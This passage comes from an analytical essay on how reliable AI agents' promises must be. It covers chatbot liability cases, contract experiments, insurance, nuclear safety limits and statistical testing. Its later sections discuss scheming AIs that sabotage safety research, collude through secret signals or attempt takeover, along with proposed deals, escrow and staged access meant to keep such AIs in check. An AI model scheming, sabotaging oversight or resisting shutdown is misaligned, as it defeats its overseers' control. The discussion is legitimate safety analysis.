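Non-payment isn't an efficient breach, because 100 is worth about as much to the supplier as to the workshop. The argument also assumes that damages cover the whole loss. A court can value machine parts fairly easily, but its estimate may be far off when the broken promise was to protect a secret.

### What courts have made of chatbots' promises

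These calculations assume that a court will hold a deployer to what its model writes. The best-known case on this point began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

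In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

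The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning it had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot's statement was accurate. It didn't find that the chatbot had made a contract. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost, so the result was much the same as if the airline had honoured the chatbot's statement. But a company that had tested its chatbot carefully might have won. Air Canada also argued that its contract terms protected it but failed to produce them, a mistake other companies can avoid.

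A Chinese court reached the opposite result in January 2026. A user named Liang had asked an AI application about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang objected, the application promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if its answer was wrong and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan, City News Service reports. The court dismissed the claim. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that an AI can't make a legally binding expression of intent by itself, and that the developer hadn't authorised the application to make one on its behalf. Neither side appealed, the law firm Gowling WLG notes, so the judgment is final.

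The two decisions had different outcomes but can be reconciled. Neither treats the software as a party that could owe money. Air Canada set up its chatbot to tell customers about the airline's own services, while the Chinese developer offered a general source of information and never put it in charge of compensation. The case for holding a workshop to its purchasing agent's orders is stronger than the case against either company, because the workshop gives the agent the task of making orders. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes how courts could reach that result through ordinary agency law, which binds a principal when its agent has authority or appears to have it.

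International rules support the same conclusion. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in December 2024, lets the parties agree on how to attribute the actions of automated systems. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person can't deny it merely because the outcome was unexpected. This would stop the workshop from disowning an order because its agent had behaved oddly. However, the rule settles only whose action it was, leaving the legal consequences to other law, and the Model Law has no binding force until a country adopts it. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers terms that businesses can put into their contracts without waiting for legislation, though the European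 Law Institute had not approved the draft of May 2026.

Under a uniform law in the United States, a contract isn't invalid merely because it is electronic, according to the law firm Proskauer. Another firm, FBT Gibbons, says it is still unsettled whether an agent's click binds the person it acts for, and who pays when an agent accepts the wrong terms. A federal appeals court ruled on AI shopping agents in August 2026, but the case was about unauthorised access to computers. The ruling left retailers free to bring contract and tort claims, according to Ballard Spahr (2026). A supplier that relies on the courts should therefore get the workshop to confirm in writing that it accepts responsibility for its agent's orders.

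### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

Agents can also write their own contracts and have software enforce them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a board game. Two players cross a four-by-four grid, and each uses a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. Both start with two green chips, for the start and the goal. The rest of one player's chips are red and the rest of the other's are blue, so they often need each other's help. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip earns 5. Players can promise chips for each other's later moves, but they can refuse to hand them over when the time comes.

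Six language models played against copies of themselves on 80 boards, with several kinds of contract. In the most successful kind, the players first negotiated which squares each would pay for. Another model turned their agreement into structured data, both players approved it, and the game then moved the chips automatically. A player that had run out of the promised chips scored zero. In a second version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a model judged before each move whether the agreement applied. The results below are averages over the six models.

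| Contract | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Games in which both players finished | Unenforced promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Enforced by code | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| In ordinary language, with a judge | 75% | 57% | 33% |

Enforcement by code clearly helped, particularly for players who couldn't finish alone. It hardly changed how often the models kept promises that the code didn't cover, though they made 38% fewer such promises. The contracts worked by taking decisions away from the models, much as the Airlock does. The contracts in ordinary language did worse, partly because players relied on contracts that were too small. These players needed further trades to reach the goal, but often cited the contract as a reason not to make any.

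The experiment provides little evidence about punishment because each game was played once, so no player could build a reputation. The share of unenforced promises that models broke ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model, and none of the models tested was a leading model at the end of 2026. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues provide more direct support for backstops, since they found that institutional incentives lowered defection in ContractSim.

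### Finding out whose agent it is

A supplier can't punish a deployer it can't identify. Chan and colleagues propose technical systems for identifying deployers, and compare the most basic one to the number plate on a car. It confirms the identity of a person or company and links it to a particular agent or to what that agent does. The identity needn't be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only when somebody has a legal claim. An agent could also have its own identifier, so that a supplier can tell whether two strange orders came from the same agent. It could also carry certificates stating, for example, which tools it can use.

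A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

Commitment devices for agents include escrow and smart contracts, programs that transfer money automatically when a condition is met. A smart contract can easily check a payment, but it needs a reliable source of information to confirm that purchased parts have arrived. Building a commitment into the agent's weights is less secure, because the user can shut the agent down.

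Payment companies have begun to build some of this. Forkast reports that Mastercard launched a scheme in June 2026 that ties each agent to a verified principal and to spending limits. Visa's agent protocol and related programme have more than 100 partners. These schemes have an obvious commercial purpose, and they cover only payments made through the companies' own networks, so they don't help a supplier that sends an invoice and waits a week for a bank transfer.

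### Where punishment doesn't reach

The simplest way for a firm to escape a bad reputation is to take a new name. Klein and Leffler assumed that a firm caught cheating couldn't do this. If it can, it loses at most what it spends on a new name and on winning trust again. A deployer that can replace its identity for 5 and get credit at once will break a promise to save 100, however valuable its old name was. Suppliers can protect themselves by asking newcomers to pay in advance, but this also burdens honest newcomers.

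Some breaches are hard to attribute. A missed payment may be due to the workshop's documents, the developer's training, software from a third company, or the supplier's confusing invoice, and each party can blame the others. If the workshop bears the blame only one time in five, its expected loss of reputation falls from 190 to 38. A cryptographic certificate of cheating would settle such disputes, but ordinary business emails don't provide one.

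Legal penalties are also limited to what the deployer owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms that can't pay for all the harm they might do. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, and so takes too little care and too many risks.

Suppose a small firm has $30,000, and its agent makes a promise that would cost the other side $100,000 if broken. The chance of a breach is 2%, and testing that costs the firm the equivalent of $500 would reduce it to 1%. The testing is worthwhile overall, since it would reduce the expected loss by $1,000. But the firm can lose at most $30,000, so testing would reduce its own expected loss by only $300, and it doesn't test.

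Shavell found that this problem is less serious when the law asks whether the firm was careful. If the firm is liable only when it skips testing, it can expect to lose 2% of $30,000, or $600, by skipping it. Testing costs $500 and removes the liability, so the firm tests. The claim against Air Canada also depended on whether the company had been careful. Liability for breach of contract usually doesn't depend on care, which suits a supplier dealing with a rich customer but gives a poor customer too little reason to test its agent. However, a rule based on care requires courts to decide how much testing is enough, and the victim of a careful deployer gets nothing.

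Correlated failure can bankrupt a deployer that looks solvent. A firm that could easily pay any one of 10,000 bills of 100 may not be able to pay all of them when a model update breaks every promise at once, so each supplier can count on being paid only if the others don't need to claim at the same time.

Other claims are too small for anyone to bring. Legal advice, the parties' time and the courts all cost money, and a supplier won't spend 300 to recover 100. The chance of an enforced claim is then zero, and a deployer could keep 100 from each of 10,000 suppliers without being sued. Moffatt paid a fee of only 125 dollars and did without a lawyer, but the decision still came 15 months after the flights. Small-claims tribunals and joint lawsuits help somewhat. Reputation does more to protect small debts, provided that the suppliers deal with the workshop regularly or talk to one another.

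### Bonds and insurance

Deposits can deal with several of these problems at once. A new deployer could place a bond with a third party, which would pay any supplier with a valid claim. The deployer would then have something to lose from the first day, and it couldn't get the money back by changing its name. The bond has to cover all the promises outstanding at one time, since a bond of 5,000 protects only 50 orders of 100. Escrow goes further and sets aside the full price of each order. Tying up 100 for a week at 5% a year costs about 0.10 in interest, far less than the supplier's gain of 10, but the fees for holding the money and checking the delivery may well be higher than the interest.

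Chan and colleagues suggest another remedy, in which the parties agree to reverse a transaction if an independent third party finds that one agent manipulated the other. They point out that easy reversals would make deployers less careful, and that a deductible could leave deployers with part of the cost. Reversal also works only when what was exchanged can be returned. A bank can return a payment, but the supplier can't recover parts that the workshop has already built into a machine.

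Insurance could cover losses beyond the deployer's own assets, but the firms that most need it have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that the firm would never have borne. A law could require firms to buy insurance. For the small firm above, a fair premium would be $2,000 without testing and $1,000 with it. If the insurer can see whether the firm tests its agent and sets the premium accordingly, the firm will spend $500 on testing to save $1,000. If the insurer can't see this, testing saves the firm nothing, and the firm may take even less care than it would without insurance, when its own $30,000 was at risk.

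Shavell (2004) concludes in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that in this second case it may be better to require deployers to own a minimum amount of assets. Such a rule shuts out small firms that could afford the losses they cause on average but not the largest one they might cause. Extending liability to the developer avoids this, since a large developer has more money, and it also controls the training. But it doesn't control what the workshop shows the model, and it would probably charge all its customers for the carelessness of a few.

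## When one breach cannot be undone

Damages, bonds and insurance help only if someone is left to claim the money and money can make up for the loss. Suppose an agent controls the gates of a dam and has promised never to open them while people are working in the channel below. If it breaks this promise once, people drown, and money can't make up for their deaths.

One can accept average-case reliability for orders of machine parts and still want far more when a breach cannot be undone. On this view, the standard should rise with the stakes. Average-case reliability is enough for breaches that somebody can put right, but a promise never to do something ruinous has to hold almost without exception, even in contexts that seldom arise in ordinary use. Part of the reason is that the reliance threshold already rises with the size of the loss. An irreversible breach also removes much of what made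 it safe to rely on an average.

### No second chance

Christiano's bound depends on retraining the system after it has done some harm, which is too late if the first bad decision is final. In that case developers have to learn from near misses, which are easy to misread. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver's account as an engineer of how the United States tries to prevent accidental nuclear explosions, describes a near miss from January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two bombs came down by parachute. The accident had damaged or activated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a detonation. Counting this as a success for the switch would overlook that crews had flown other bombs with the same switch in the wrong position, because of shorted wires or human error.

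In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) compares such escapes to Russian roulette and remarks that someone who survives one round shouldn't decide that the game is safe. If you think a six-chamber revolver is equally likely to hold one bullet or none, one harmless pull of the trigger should lower your estimate of the chance of a bullet only from 50% to about 45%.

If money can't make up for the loss, the prospect of damages no longer lowers the reliance threshold. Future business also stops being an incentive to keep a commitment when a breach would destroy the party that made it, or make that party so powerful that it no longer needs anyone's trust.

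The supplier that loses 90 on one order can earn it back on the next nine. A ruined supplier gets no more orders, so the relevant measure is the chance of never being ruined. With a 1% chance of ruin each year, the chance of surviving 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Survival after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 60% | 37% |
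| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |

If an agent makes a million decisions a year, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing ruin, the chance of ruin within the year is 63%. For a 99% chance of avoiding ruin for 50 years, the chance per decision would have to be about one in five billion, which is too low to confirm with any practical number of tests.

### How rare is rare enough

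The American military has had to set numerical limits for a promise of this kind, that its nuclear weapons will not explode by accident. According to Weaver, an early study assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended limiting the chance of an accidental explosion to one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs, which are much less powerful. The more powerful weapons had the stricter limit, but the limit for atomic bombs was loose enough that it would have allowed a 33% chance of an accidental explosion over 50 years.

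In 1968 Carl Walske, a Department of Defense official, set the nuclear weapon safety limits that essentially still apply. In normal storage and operation, the chance that a component fault sets off a nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.

The limit for abnormal conditions assumes that an accident has happened. Before 1968, some agencies instead multiplied the risk by the small probability of an accident. That made a weapon look safer without changing how it would behave in a fire, much as the average keep rate A hides how a model behaves in a rare context. Walske's rule is close to a worst-case standard, but it allows a tiny failure rate and covers only the conditions that planners have described.

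Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory where Weaver works, couldn't show from the accident record that a weapon met these limits, because there had been too few accidents. When they burned circuit boards, they found that parts meant to block electricity behaved unpredictably. They therefore put the detonators behind barriers and let power through only in response to a signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. They used a mechanical switch for this, which stays in the safe position if it breaks. The dam's operators could similarly lock the gates shut until every worker has returned a key, and the agent's keep rate would then hardly matter.

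### Threats need far less

A threat is also a statement about what one will do later, but it works best when nobody ever has to carry it out. Suppose the purchasing agent announces that the workshop will drop any supplier that pads its invoices. Let G be what a supplier gains by padding if the workshop doesn't carry out the threat, C what it loses if the workshop does, and t the probability that it does. (C no longer stands for the set of contexts.) Padding is worth (1 − t)G − tC on expectation, so an honest invoice is the better choice if

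t > G / (G + C).

If padding brings in 10 and losing the workshop's business costs 1,000, the threshold for carrying out the threat is 10/1,010, or about 1%. An agent that carried it out 2% of the time would be about twice as reliable as it needs to be, even though an agent that paid its bills that rarely would be useless.

Schelling derived the same threshold in the form 1/(1 + X), where X is the loss as a multiple of the gain. He also pointed out that someone who makes a promise bears a loss when it succeeds, while someone who makes a threat bears a loss when it fails. A threatener may therefore want the threat to be no more certain than necessary. Suppose the threatener gains 1 if the threat deters the other side and loses 100 if it has to carry the threat out. Suppose also that 2% of threats fail however large they are, perhaps because the message never arrives. If the threatener always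 carries out a failed threat, making the threat is worth 0.98 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02, worse than making no threat. If it carries out only 1% of failed threats, making the threat is worth 0.98 − 0.02 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.96.

Accidents are another reason for moderation. Schelling gives the example of a guard dog, which may also bite people who aren't trespassing. If a fiercer dog bites more trespassers and more innocent people, its owner should want one that is only just fierce enough to deter trespassers.

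The other side may also doubt that anyone would choose to carry out a threat that would ruin both sides. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", where the outcome is partly outside the threatener's control. A country that starts a limited war can threaten a general one without having to decide on it, because its opponent only has to fear that the fighting will get out of hand. Ellsberg wrote in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) that the threatener's task is to make the threat sufficiently plausible, a much lower standard than certainty.

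Handing the decision to a machine might have a similar effect, because the machine may act when its owner would rather not. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO with nuclear attack if it intervenes. Some were told that a computer would launch the attack automatically, and others that people would decide. Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch, and it made members of parliament 9 points more likely to support backing down. The politicians did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable, so perhaps they were less sure what would happen. These effects are modest and come from answers to a hypothetical scenario.

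The target of a threat can also search for a context in which the model won't carry it out. Threats therefore have a worst case too, but in the example the threat works even if the model carries it out only slightly more than 1% of the time in that context.

### Always and never

Nuclear forces have to threaten use and promise restraint with the same weapons. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. As Lewis and Tertrais (2019) summarise it in *Pressing the Button*, the weapons should always launch on a legitimate order and never without one. Measures that serve one aim can harm the other. When Sandia's engineers wanted an extra safety switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that it was one more part that could fail when the weapon was needed.

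If a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter an enemy, a safety switch that lowers the chance that a warhead works from 99% to 95% barely weakens deterrence, and it may prevent a catastrophe. This suggests that preventing an accidental or unauthorized detonation should usually take priority over making sure the warhead works. However, an enemy might plan a first strike to kill everyone who could order retaliation. Deterrence then depends on the chance of retaliation after that strike, which may be far lower than the average.

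Most nuclear states say that at least two people must agree at certain steps. Suppose each of two officers would wrongly agree to a launch one time in 1,000 and obey a genuine order 99% of the time. If their errors are independent, requiring both reduces wrongful launches to one in a million, while obedience falls only to 98%. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that states requiring a collective decision seem less credible to potential adversaries.

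Two copies of one model would be a poor substitute for the two officers because the copies tend to fail on the same tasks. With the 90% overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues found, the second copy would reduce wrongful launches by only about 5%.

Governments have begun to promise restraint in their use of AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, welcomes this agreement but notes that it isn't binding. He also writes that the standard of reliability in nuclear operations "is absolute". No machine or person meets an absolute standard. Walske's limits show that even weapon designers work to a numerical standard, though one many thousands of times stricter than anything deterrence requires.

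### Deals with AIs that may be misaligned

Some researchers who worry about losing control of AI are considering promises with even higher stakes. A schemer is an AI that has aims its developers didn't intend, hides this, and works strategically towards those aims. In 2025, Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposed offering schemers payment for their cooperation. It concentrates on early schemers, which have at most about a 1% chance of gaining substantial control of the future, either themselves or through a successor. They have few good alternatives to a deal, because a more capable model will soon replace them and may not share their aims.

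The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI might promise to demonstrate its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research, report the security holes it knows about, and reveal any signals that its copies use to collude. It might also promise not to try to take over the company.

As with the purchasing agent, one run makes the promise and others have to keep it. An AI might agree to the deal in a negotiation while thousands of other runs, with no information about it, carry on sabotaging research. Redwood Research suggests three remedies. The AI could write a summary of the deal for the developer to put at the start of later inputs, it might know a secret signal that its other runs would recognise, or the developer could train it on documents about the deal. Redwood Research thinks training is probably the best option in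 practice, though it isn't sure how well any of them would work. An advantage of training is that it changes the policy, so it can affect runs whose input doesn't mention the deal.

An AI may not believe in some contexts that it ever made a deal. It may also scheme only in some contexts, so the runs that agree to a deal may not be the ones that scheme. Transformer's June 2026 article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* also questions whether an agreement made in one chat binds the AI in others.

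It may also take years to find out whether the AI complied. Nobody today can reliably tell whether a model held back its best ideas for safety research. Redwood Research therefore proposes keeping most of the payment in escrow, storing records of what the AI did, and letting future investigators with better tools judge whether it complied. This could deter sabotage. If the payment is worth 100 to the AI and the investigators have a 50% chance of discovering sabotage, sabotage worth less than 50 to the AI would leave it worse off on average. But the method works only if humans can still investigate, and they couldn't if an AI broke its promise not to take over and succeeded.

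By 2026, some supporters of deals were arguing for smaller ones that humans can verify soon. The promises differ greatly in what they require.

| What the AI promises | How many runs have to comply | When humans can check |
|---|---|---|
| To show evidence of its misalignment | Perhaps only one | Often at once |
| To do honest safety research | Many, over weeks or months | Partly at once, partly years later |
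| Never to attempt a takeover | Nearly all, for as long as the model runs | Perhaps only when it is too late |

If a model suddenly does far better on a test it had been failing on purpose, people can check that evidence the same day. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* notes that a single conversation could yield a lot of information, so it matters less whether the AI sticks to the deal elsewhere. Even a mediocre average rate of keeping this kind of promise is acceptable, because a breach wastes little more than the conversation. The commenter adds that the evidence may not convince sceptics, which would make it much less valuable.

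Transformer describes a small deal that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tried with the model Claude 3 Opus. They let it object to tasks instead of lying to them, and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money made no more difference than just offering to pass its objections on to Fish, who works on model welfare. Payment could even backfire, because a model that can earn $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its own scheming has a reason to scheme and save the evidence.

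### Whether such an AI would keep its word

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people shouldn't make deals that depend on what a superintelligent AI does later. They expect such an AI to destroy humanity. They consider an AI that humans could still shut down, which offers to share the universe with humans if they let it become superintelligent.

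They doubt that the AI would value promises for their own sake. The usual explanation for humans' dislike of cheating is that they dealt with the same people repeatedly, and evolution could produce a general instinct more easily than a case-by-case calculation about reputation. AI training is a different process and is unlikely to produce the same instinct. Even humans often break their promises when they become much stronger than the other side. European colonists, for example, broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist.

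The AI wouldn't have a practical reason to keep its word either, since nobody can punish a superintelligence. In the reputation formula, it would have no future business to lose, so any gain from a breach would be enough reason to commit one.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument holds even if some AIs would keep their commitments. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. You gain $2,000 or lose $8,000, so the reliance threshold is 80%. Buying would be a good bet if nine cars in ten worked and you were offered one at random, but salesmen who notice that you can't tell working cars from broken ones will offer you the broken ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans are in this position with AI, because we can't tell from examining a young AI what it will decide once it is superintelligent. An average across AIs would therefore be misleading.

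They accept that keeping promises can be rational between agents that can read each other's minds. Their colleagues at the research institute where they work designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code is different. But humans can't prove this kind of thing about an AI. And a weak AI can't bind the stronger one it becomes, just as most adults don't feel bound by what they promised at age four.

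The argument is persuasive for a promise the AI must keep after it has become unstoppable. It is much weaker against Redwood Research's proposal, which predates the book and mostly concerns AIs that can't take over and never will. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that weaker AIs may keep deals. A deal for evidence that humans can check today doesn't depend on the AI keeping its word.

Defenders of deals also reply that an AI with a poor chance of taking over has a practical reason to comply, because it would lose its payment if it tried and failed. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes strengthening this reason by training AIs to be risk-averse, so that they prefer, for example, a certain $40 to an even chance of $100. Suppose that a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, failure is worth nothing, and humans offer 40. An AI that cares only about the expected amount accepts the offer if its chance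 of success is below 40%. An AI that values resources by their square root accepts if its chance is below 63%. Deals would therefore work with more AIs, provided that the training succeeds and its effects last. Risk aversion doesn't help against an AI that is certain to win, which is the case Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

An AI might also hesitate to break a commitment because it can't tell a real opportunity from a test. That may restrain it for a while, but the same suspicion gives it reason to doubt that a deal it is offered is real.

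### Compared with having no deal

A strict rule can lead people astray even when the stakes are this high, because refusing a deal may be dangerous too. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% without a deal, 4% if the AI makes a deal and keeps it, and 11% if it makes one and breaks it. With a keep rate of 70%, the risk is

0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 11% = 6.1%.

The deal removes more than a third of the risk. Someone who looked only at the worst case would reject it, because a breach raises the risk from 10% to 11%. But the deal lowers the risk as long as it is kept more than one time in seven, or about 14% of the time. The formula for the reliance threshold gives the same answer, since keeping the deal lowers the risk by 6 percentage points, breaking it raises the risk by 1, and 1/(6 + 1) is about 14%. The threshold is this low because the catastrophe could happen even without the deal, and a breach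 makes it only slightly more likely.

This is the best argument for average-case reasoning about irreversible breaches, but its conclusion depends heavily on the other figures.

| Situation | Risk without a deal | Risk if kept | Risk if broken | Keep rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deal above | 10% | 4% | 11% | 14% |
| Humans relax their checks because of the deal | 10% | 4% | 30% | 77% |
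| Humans can wait instead of running the AI | 2% | 4% | 11% | None is high enough |

If the deal makes people less careful, a keep rate of 70% is no longer enough, and the risk rises to 11.8%. A developer should therefore keep its other safeguards after making a deal. The figure without a deal must also describe the best alternative, which may be to leave the model switched off. Yudkowsky and Soares warn buyers against convincing themselves that they have no other option, and a company racing its rivals can easily convince itself of this.

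The 70% also has to apply in the contexts that matter. An AI that keeps its word in ordinary work but breaks it whenever a takeover looks feasible could have an excellent average and still be useless as a partner. Even 6.1% is a terrible risk to take repeatedly. After five such decisions, the chance of having survived is 73%, which is better than the 59% without deals but still too low to accept.

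### Making one large commitment into many small ones

The parties can sometimes avoid a single irreversible risk by dividing the commitment. Suppose a supplier plans to ship parts worth 10,000 on credit to an agent that pays 99% of the time. If it sends them all together, it has a 1% chance of losing 10,000, which might bankrupt it. If it sends 100 shipments worth 100 each and stops at the first missed payment, the chance of at least one missed payment rises to 63%, but the most it can lose is 100. Its expected loss falls from 100 to about 63. The agent is no more reliable than before, but its average reliability is now a reasonable guide because the supplier can survive a breach and learn from it.

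Staging of this kind depends on the supplier noticing a breach before the next stage begins. If a missed payment comes to light only after five more shipments have left, the supplier can lose 600. A cap, such as a limit on what the agent may owe at any one time, restricts the loss even when the supplier is slow to notice. The cap has to cover all copies of the agent together, because a limit of 100 per copy still allows a loss of a million if 10,000 copies fail at once.

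Delay gives people time to step in. If large payments wait a day and a reviewer stops 95% of the wrongful ones, a breach rate of 0.1% falls to 0.005%. At the dam, gates that open slowly after a siren would give the workers time to climb out, so a broken promise wouldn't necessarily kill anyone. Rollback restores the earlier state, for example by recovering deleted files from a backup the agent can't reach.

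Under Redwood Research's proposal, the foundation would pay in stages as the developer confirms each part of the AI's compliance. A developer could also give the AI access to more systems only after it has behaved well with fewer.

But a party that intends to cheat can behave well until the last stage. In a game of exactly ten rounds, a player gains by cheating in the tenth, when the other can no longer retaliate. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the usual remedy of leaving the number of rounds to chance, but add that in real life it is sometimes obvious that the game is over, because one side has become strong enough to ignore the other. Staging therefore protects people only if no stage gives the AI the power to prevent them from responding. Such a stage may be hard to recognise in advance, since many small grants of access, each easy to withdraw, can add up to a dependence that nobody can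 reverse.

Other commitments can't be divided at all. Nobody can take back a published secret, or delete a model's weights from the computers of strangers who have downloaded them. Delay also helps little when a decision can't wait. Shanahan notes that leaders who must decide on a nuclear launch before incoming missiles land may have only minutes. In such cases the party at risk needs a barrier that works whatever the model does, like the lock on the dam. If no such barrier exists, that party has to compare the risk of relying on the model's promise with the risk of doing without it.

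## Can a counterparty find out how reliable a commitment is?

To compare those risks, the party has to know the keep rate, which the examples so far have given. A real supplier has to look at the agent's past orders, run its own tests or take the deployer's word for it. If none of these reveals the average, knowing that 98% would be good enough is little help to the supplier.

People who favour average-case reliability think a counterparty can measure it by sampling, much as a factory tests some of its output. Supporters of the strict view reply that a sample describes only the contexts it came from, and that a model may behave differently when nobody is testing it. But their own standard is even harder to measure, because one bad context shows that W, the worst-case keep rate, is low, while no number of good ones can show that it is high. This is one reason they prefer proofs and barriers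 to tests.

### Counting breaches

Suppose the supplier watches n orders and the agent pays for all of them. If the agent's breach rate is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent with a higher breach rate would have had at least a 95% chance of missing at least one payment. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the breach rate is below 3/n, and call this the rule of three.

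| Breach rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost at 5 cents a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $1.45 |
| 1% | 299 | $15 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $150 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | $150,000 |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion | $150 million |

The supplier of machine parts can tolerate a breach rate of 10%, so it needs to see only 29 orders without a breach, while the supplier that would lose its factory if the commitment were broken needs to see about three million.

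These tests also reject many good agents. An agent with a breach rate of 0.5% meets a 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a breach. If the tester allows one breach, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test needs about 470 trials instead of 299.

The bound applies only to the distribution that the trials came from. In the earlier table, a colleague's mistaken note turned up in one order in 1,000, so 29 orders would probably not include one, and they can't include a document that a searcher writes next month. The trials also have to be independent, and 29 invoices from one template may be equivalent to far fewer trials. But a supplier that samples its own orders learns how the agent treats that supplier, which it couldn't learn from a market-wide average.

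Testing with real orders is also slow. At one a week, 29 orders take more than half a year, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Simulated orders are much faster, but the supplier needs the workshop's cooperation to run them, because the result depends on the workshop's instructions and software as well as the model.

### Forecasting contexts that have not come up

Counting breaches ignores how likely an agent was to break the commitments it kept. An agent that paid may have had a one-in-a-million or a one-in-five chance of not paying. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability and use it to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test.

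They define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that the model's output shows a particular behaviour. For a commitment, the query is the context and the behaviour is a breach, so the elicitation probability is 1 − k(c). They forecast three quantities for a model that will face n queries:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50%.
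- The aggregate risk is the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once if the model answers each query once. With elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The aggregate risk can be high when the other two are low, because many small chances add up.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size. If the highest breach probability among n contexts is 10 to the power −x, Jones and colleagues expect x to shrink by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 contexts has a breach probability of one in 10,000 (x = 4) and the worst of 1,000 has one in 1,000 (x = 3), the factor is 3/4. The value of x should then be 2.25 for 10,000 contexts and about 1.7 for 100,000, which correspond to worst breach probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%. Jones and colleagues fit this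 pattern to the ten highest probabilities in a test and extend it to larger numbers of contexts.

When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse (getting a model to explain how to make dangerous substances) were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts of the worst-query risk were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the queries instead of the worst ones.

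An error of a factor of ten is large for a counterparty with a threshold to meet. If the forecast is 2%, the true rate might be 0.2%, which the supplier can easily tolerate, or 20%, which it can't.

Another of their experiments is closer to commitments. Models with different standing instructions chose between two actions, one of which would, for example, give the model more power or help it avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability that a model would choose that action were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points where no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above one half. The experiment used artificial multiple-choice questions, so a model might act differently in real work.

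All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, a case the experiments did not cover. The worst-query risk therefore lies between the average-case and worst-case standards. It describes the worst context likely to arise by chance in n uses, which is useful to a bank that holds 100,000 promises, but it is little help in judging a context that somebody has searched for.

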